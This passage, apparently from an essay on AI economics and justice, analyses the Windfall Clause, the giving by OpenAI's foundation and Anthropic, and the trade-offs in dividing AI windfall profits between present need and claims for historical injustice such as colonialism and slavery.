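The firm gives away about a tenth of its profit. At today's world output of around $120 trillion, it would earn $2.4 trillion and owe about $251 billion.

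Most of the money comes from the third bracket, so smaller firms would owe very little. At its current rate of profit, Nvidia would owe about $1.4 billion a year, or slightly more because the Clause applies to profit before tax. A firm earning 1 per cent of gross world product, or $1.2 trillion, would give away only $10.8 billion. An income floor of $3 a day would cost about $500 billion a year, and a single firm would need to earn about 3 per cent of gross world product to owe that much.

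The total also depends on how many firms share the profits. One firm earning 10 per cent of gross world product would owe about $2.2 trillion. Ten independent firms earning 1 per cent each would make the same total profit but together owe $108 billion, a twentieth as much. This fits the Clause's purpose of dealing with extreme concentration of wealth, but it means that poor people would receive far less from a competitive AI industry than from a monopoly, however much they needed the money. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* makes a related objection, that the Clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree.

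O'Keefe and colleagues set the threshold high partly so that firms would sign. For a firm with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, they estimated the cost of signing at about $650 million in present terms, around 60 per cent more than the largest American corporate donor gave in 2015. A firm with a 10 per cent chance would face ten times that cost, so companies have less reason to sign as their prospects improve. No leading AI company appears to have signed.

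If a firm signed the clause, its promise would be a contract with a distributor, an organisation that would pass the money on and could sue the firm for payment. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts allow directors to make reasonable gifts because giving can benefit the company, for example by earning goodwill. A gift of $251 billion would look unreasonable, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that judges should consider the expected cost on the day the firm signed. They also expect shareholders to have about three years from that day to challenge the contract. Their argument is plausible, but no court has ruled on anything like it.

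### Who would receive it

O'Keefe and colleagues want the money to do as much good as possible per dollar, with safeguards against misuse. They also want the public to see the spending as legitimate and firms to be willing to sign the clause. They ask whether states should get equal shares, whether shares should depend on population, and whether poorer states should get more money or get it sooner. They don't ask whether it matters how a state became poor, and their list of options doesn't mention past wrongs.

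The options that *The Windfall Clause* does list would have very different results. If the 193 members of the United Nations shared $240 billion equally, each would get about $1.24 billion. That is roughly 85 cents for each person in India and more than $100,000 for each person in Tuvalu. A rule based on population would give each person in either country about $30.

An appendix sketches three ways to run the fund. In one, expert managers would make grants to the projects that raised welfare most per dollar. In another, every living person would be an equal beneficiary of a trust. The present Windfall Trust takes its name from this idea. In the third, teams would use AI to pursue the UN's development goals. The first would mostly favour the poor and the second would treat everyone alike, but neither would distinguish between Pellar, which an empire plundered, and Dorran, which suffered only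 droughts.

The 2020 proposal cites an episode from colonial history as a precedent for corporate generosity. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made enormous profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars for social welfare in the colony. The governor refused because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

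The case shows, as O'Keefe and colleagues intend, that a company can offer to share a windfall. But the uranium came from Congolese land under a colonial government that the Congolese had not chosen. On Nozick's theory, the company may have been offering to return a small part of what it had no right to take. The Clause includes no way to distinguish a partial repayment from a gift, and the two can look the same in a company's accounts.

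### What companies have promised so far

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap went to its nonprofit parent. Market Memo's newsletter article *Breaking down Anthropic's ownership* reports that OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025 because it was too complex for the capital markets. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

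The foundation now has a stake of about 26 per cent and rights to further shares. This is better for it than the old cap unless there is a windfall. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion under the cap, so that they could take out at most $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the foundation would have got nothing under the cap, whereas a 26 per cent stake would give it $130 billion. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the foundation would have got $4 trillion under the cap, and the stake would give it $1.3 trillion.

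The foundation's stake and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest American charity by assets. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, and its priorities include disease research and reducing harm from AI, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its giving has since grown, and IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million over the past eight months.

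Anthropic put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund in October 2026. Its board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline, so the public's portion could grow with the company's success, as it would under the Windfall Clause. But the additions are optional, and Anthropic wholly owns the fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations". That phrase could cover the descendants of wronged people, but Anthropic's example is workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

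The seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80 per cent of their own shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, based this estimate on the last private share price. At the price of the public offering three weeks later, the pledge was worth $112 billion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, notes that the company's own filing says the pledges are not legally binding, and that the founders have not decided when, how much or to whom they will give. She also reports that the Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, has no timetable for payouts.

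The founders' stated interests are forward-looking. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), one of them, Jared Kaplan, recalls an early conversation with another, Dario Amodei, about which charitable causes could do the most good. Someone who chooses causes that way would probably use history, if at all, as a clue to where people are poor.

The foundation's assets and Anthropic's fund total about $241 billion, close to what the Clause would require in one year from a firm earning 2 per cent of gross world product. But that total is a single holding of shares, not a yearly payment. Spending 5 per cent of it a year on the world's poorest 3 billion people would give each person about $4 a year.

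### Dividing $240 billion

In a hypothetical world of 8 billion people, group A is 2 billion poor people whose ancestors suffered conquest, slavery or colonial extraction. Group B is 1 billion people who are just as poor but have no such history. Group C is the other 5 billion, who all live above a basic income floor. An AI fund has $240 billion to give away this year.

| Rule for dividing $240 billion | Group A (2 billion, poor, wronged) | Group B (1 billion, poor) | Group C (5 billion, above the floor) |
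|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $60 billion ($30 each) | $30 billion ($30 each) | $150 billion ($30 each) |
| Need alone | $160 billion ($80 each) | $80 billion ($80 each) | $0 |
| Claims alone | $240 billion ($120 each) | $0 | $0 |
| 20% set-aside for claims, the rest by need | $176 billion ($88 each) | $64 billion ($64 each) | $0 |

Replacing equal shares with a rule based on need raises the payment to each person in group A by $50, while adding a set-aside for their claims raises it by only another $8. An advocate for wronged peoples who had to choose between these changes should start by arguing against equal shares, which would also bring in group B as an ally.

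Group B would oppose the set-aside, because each of its members loses $16, a fifth of what they would have got by need, so that each member of group A can gain $8. The loss per person is twice the gain because group B is half the size of group A. If the fund paid only claims, group B would get nothing, and paying the Brattle estimate for slavery alone, $100 trillion or more, would take a fund of this size over 400 years.

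These figures apply when every claimant is poor, but some wronged peoples are now rich. Suppose a rich group C has 1 billion people whose claims are as good as those of group A. The $48 billion set-aside is then split among 3 billion claimants, who get $16 each. Group A gets $160 billion in total, the same as it would get by need alone. Group B still loses $16 billion, all of which goes to people who are not poor. The same thing happened to Tomas when Ines's comfortable cousin arrived. A set-aside that pays only poor claimants avoids this problem.

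O'Keefe and colleagues already allow an exception to the principle that a fund should never take money from the poor for another purpose, which someone might use to reject any set-aside. They worry that people in richer countries might object to getting nothing, and suggest the fund could guarantee projects in every country a set amount, perhaps in proportion to population. If the fund reserved 10 per cent of the $240 billion this way, group C would get $15 billion that would otherwise go to the poor. That is almost as much as the 20 per cent set-aside takes from group B.

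Their reason is practical, since a fund that loses political support helps nobody. But if a fund may divert $15 billion from the poor to keep better-off countries content, its managers can't dismiss the claims of wronged people merely because meeting them would cost about as much.

### A fund ten times larger

Now suppose the fund has $2.4 trillion a year and each of the 3 billion poor people falls $500 short of the floor. For a single firm to owe $2.4 trillion under the Clause's rates, it would have to earn more than 10 per cent of gross world product, so AI would have changed the world enormously. Bringing everyone up to the floor costs $1.5 trillion and leaves $900 billion. If scarcity had only suspended group A's claims, as in dormant supersession, they would revive here.

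| Rule for the $900 billion left after the floor | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $1,225 billion ($612.50 each) | $612.5 billion ($612.50 each) | $562.5 billion ($112.50 each) |
| $480 billion for claims, the rest in equal shares | $1,585 billion ($792.50 each) | $552.5 billion ($552.50 each) | $262.5 billion ($52.50 each) |
| All of it for claims | $1,900 billion ($950 each) | $500 billion ($500 each) | $0 |

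(Each total includes the $500 a head that brings groups A and B up to the floor.)

Nobody is below the floor in any row. With $240 billion, paying claims left people in group B, who were already $500 short, further behind. Here it leaves them with less above the floor. This should satisfy a sufficientarian, but a luck egalitarian would still object, because group B would be poorer than group C through no fault of its own. A luck egalitarian would divide the $900 billion equally among people in both poor groups, at $300 per person.

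The order of payment matters for mid-sized funds. If a $1.6 trillion fund first sets aside 20 per cent for claims, it has $1.28 trillion left for the floor, and each poor person gets about $427 instead of $500. If it pays for the floor first, each poor person gets $500 and group A receives the remaining $100 billion, or $50 per member. Setting aside 20 per cent first leaves somebody below the floor unless the fund has at least $1.875 trillion.

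A contract could therefore promise claimants a share that begins only after the fund has paid for the floor. This would take nothing from the poor, and it would cost a firm little to sign because it would take effect only after a very large windfall. For the same reason, the promise may be worth little to claimants, who could wait decades and receive nothing. They would have good reason to ask for something in the meantime.

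A set-aside for a fixed debt can also end. If group A's claims were worth $4.8 trillion and earned no further interest, $480 billion a year would clear them in ten years, and that annual sum would then return to the common fund.

### Five ways to bring in the past

A fund could reserve money for claims, as in the examples above. It could instead give extra weight to the needs of wronged people, use history only to break ties, or give claimants seats on its board. Or it could leave historical debts to a separate settlement with those who owe them. No AI fund has tried any of these, so the judgments in the table are inferences from older cases and the law.

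| Option | Proof required | Cost to group B, from $240 billion | Legal risk | Political legitimacy | Firms' willingness to sign | Danger of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% set-aside | High | $16 billion | High in the US | Disputed, but the reason is clear | Lower | Affects a fifth of the fund |
| Extra weight of 1.375 | Medium | $16 billion | High in the US | Weak | Lower | Could affect the whole fund |
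| Tie-breaker | Low, except in close cases | Close to nothing | Medium | Fairly strong | Little changed | Small |
| Seats on the board | Low | Nothing directly | Low | Depends on who fills them | Slightly lower | Small |
| Separate settlement | High, but outside the fund | Nothing | Low for the fund | Strong for the fund | Highest | None for the fund, severe for claimants |

A set-aside makes clear how much money is for past injustice and how much is for need, but its size doesn't change with the number of people who can prove a claim. If only 100 million people in group A had the necessary records, they would share the whole $48 billion, at $480 each, and the rest of group A would get no more than group B. Scaling the reserve to the number of proven claims would remove this unfair bonus, but it wouldn't help anyone who lacked records.

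The legal risk is greatest in the United States, where most leading AI companies are based. The limits on racial classifications that bind the government don't bind private charities in the same way, but a civil rights law of 1866, passed to protect people newly freed from slavery, forbids them to refuse a contract on grounds of race. In June 2024 a federal appeals court in Atlanta relied on that law to block a contest in which the Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm, offered $20,000 grants to businesses owned by Black women. The court held that the contest was probably a contract because entrants had to accept its rules. A set-aside for the descendants of enslaved Africans could fail for the same reason. One that paid tribes or countries would be safer, though it would miss many Black Americans.

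Firms' reluctance is harder to measure, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models their decision to join the Clause. The model includes "donation enmity", a measure of how badly the funded causes match a firm's own values. Suppose a firm's directors value a dollar spent on malaria nets at 60 cents and a dollar spent on historical claims at 20 cents. They would see giving a dollar for nets as a loss of 40 cents. If a fifth of each dollar goes to claims, the loss rises to 48 cents. Since the Clause is voluntary, some firms that would have signed at 40 cents will refuse at 48. A firm whose staff cared more about colonial history than about malaria would prefer to fund claims, though the published priorities of OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's fund don't suggest that either company is such a firm.

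#### Weighting need

Instead of reserving money, the fund could count each dollar of need in group A as $1.375. In this imaginary world, that gives each person in group A $88 and each person in group B $64, the same as the 20 per cent set-aside. The two methods give different results once the assumptions change. A rich claimant gets nothing from the weighting, because 1.375 times zero need is still zero. If only 100 million people can prove a claim, each gets 1.375 times as much as other poor people under the weighting, but eight and a half times as much under the set-aside.

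That makes weighting a better rule in theory, but harder to defend in public. A manager would have to tell a hungry woman in group B that her hunger counts for about three-quarters as much as her neighbour's. Under a set-aside she would still get $64, but the manager could say that her neighbour received $64 for hunger and $24 for a debt. The second explanation is more respectful because it treats the two women's hunger alike.

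Weighting is also more likely than a set-aside to delay payments, because every payment depends on the list of wronged groups. A lawsuit over whether one group belongs on the list could stop the whole fund, while a dispute over a set-aside would have to delay only the reserve.

#### Breaking ties

If history were used only to break ties between people or projects, it would not affect the $240 billion in cash, because a fund can always split cash evenly. It would matter only in choices between projects that can't be divided, such as a power grid for Pellar or one for Dorran, where a coin toss is usually fairer than deciding by history.

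Exact ties are also rare. A fund that scored projects out of 100 might treat any two within five points as equal, and history would then decide many more cases. Within those five points the tie-breaker would work like extra weight, and group B would lose more money. A tie-breaker is cheap and easy to sign because it rarely changes the outcome, but for the same reason it achieves little, and claimants might fairly call it a gesture.

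#### Seats on the board

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest dividing the seats on one fund's board among governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives. Adding members chosen by wronged peoples would not require estimating what anybody lost, but it would require agreement on who speaks for them, which has caused divisions among the Sioux and among the descendants of enslaved Africans. Firms might like this slightly less, since each new seat would dilute their influence.

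The seats would give claimants less control over money than they appear to. To prevent corruption, another of the 2020 sketches would bar managers from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country. Under this sensible rule, a Haitian member could vote on other countries' grants but not on those that mainly benefit Haiti.

Claimants' representatives would be more useful when the board writes its rules. They could oppose conditions on payments that are arguably repayments, or a rule that favours countries with better power grids. People from Dorran would need seats for much the same reasons, so this argument for seats is based partly on present poverty.

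A right to sue might give claimants more power than a vote would. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne proposed that a charity's charter should give an outside party the right to monitor its managers and sue them. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend this for a windfall fund. A claimants' organisation could hold this right and use it to enforce any promise in the charter that payments would not settle any historical claims.

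#### A separate settlement

Under the last option, the fund divides its money by need alone, while France settles separately with Haiti, and the United States with the Sioux. Unlike a government that owes the debts, a private fund has no reason to delay payments to group B until France pays. Firms should find this the easiest option to sign, because they wouldn't have to take a position on colonial history.

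Taxes could strengthen this arrangement. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax replace a firm's obligation under the Clause, but not a carelessly designed national one. A government that taxed AI profits in addition to the Clause could use that revenue to pay its own debts for historical injustice without reducing the money promised to the world's poor.

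The weakness is that nobody has to settle, and a rich fund might make it easier to refuse. A French minister could point out that Haitians were already receiving money from AI. That money would be unrelated to any settlement, but the argument would be convenient and some voters would accept it.

The fund could help by paying for research and legal work. One-tenth of 1 per cent of $240 billion, or $240 million a year, would employ 2,000 historians and lawyers at $120,000 each. They could search archives, record oral histories and prepare cases for peoples who have never been able to afford it, including those whose conquerors kept no accounts. Each poor person in groups A and B would receive 8 cents a year less. The claimants would have better evidence, but they would still have to persuade the debtors to pay.
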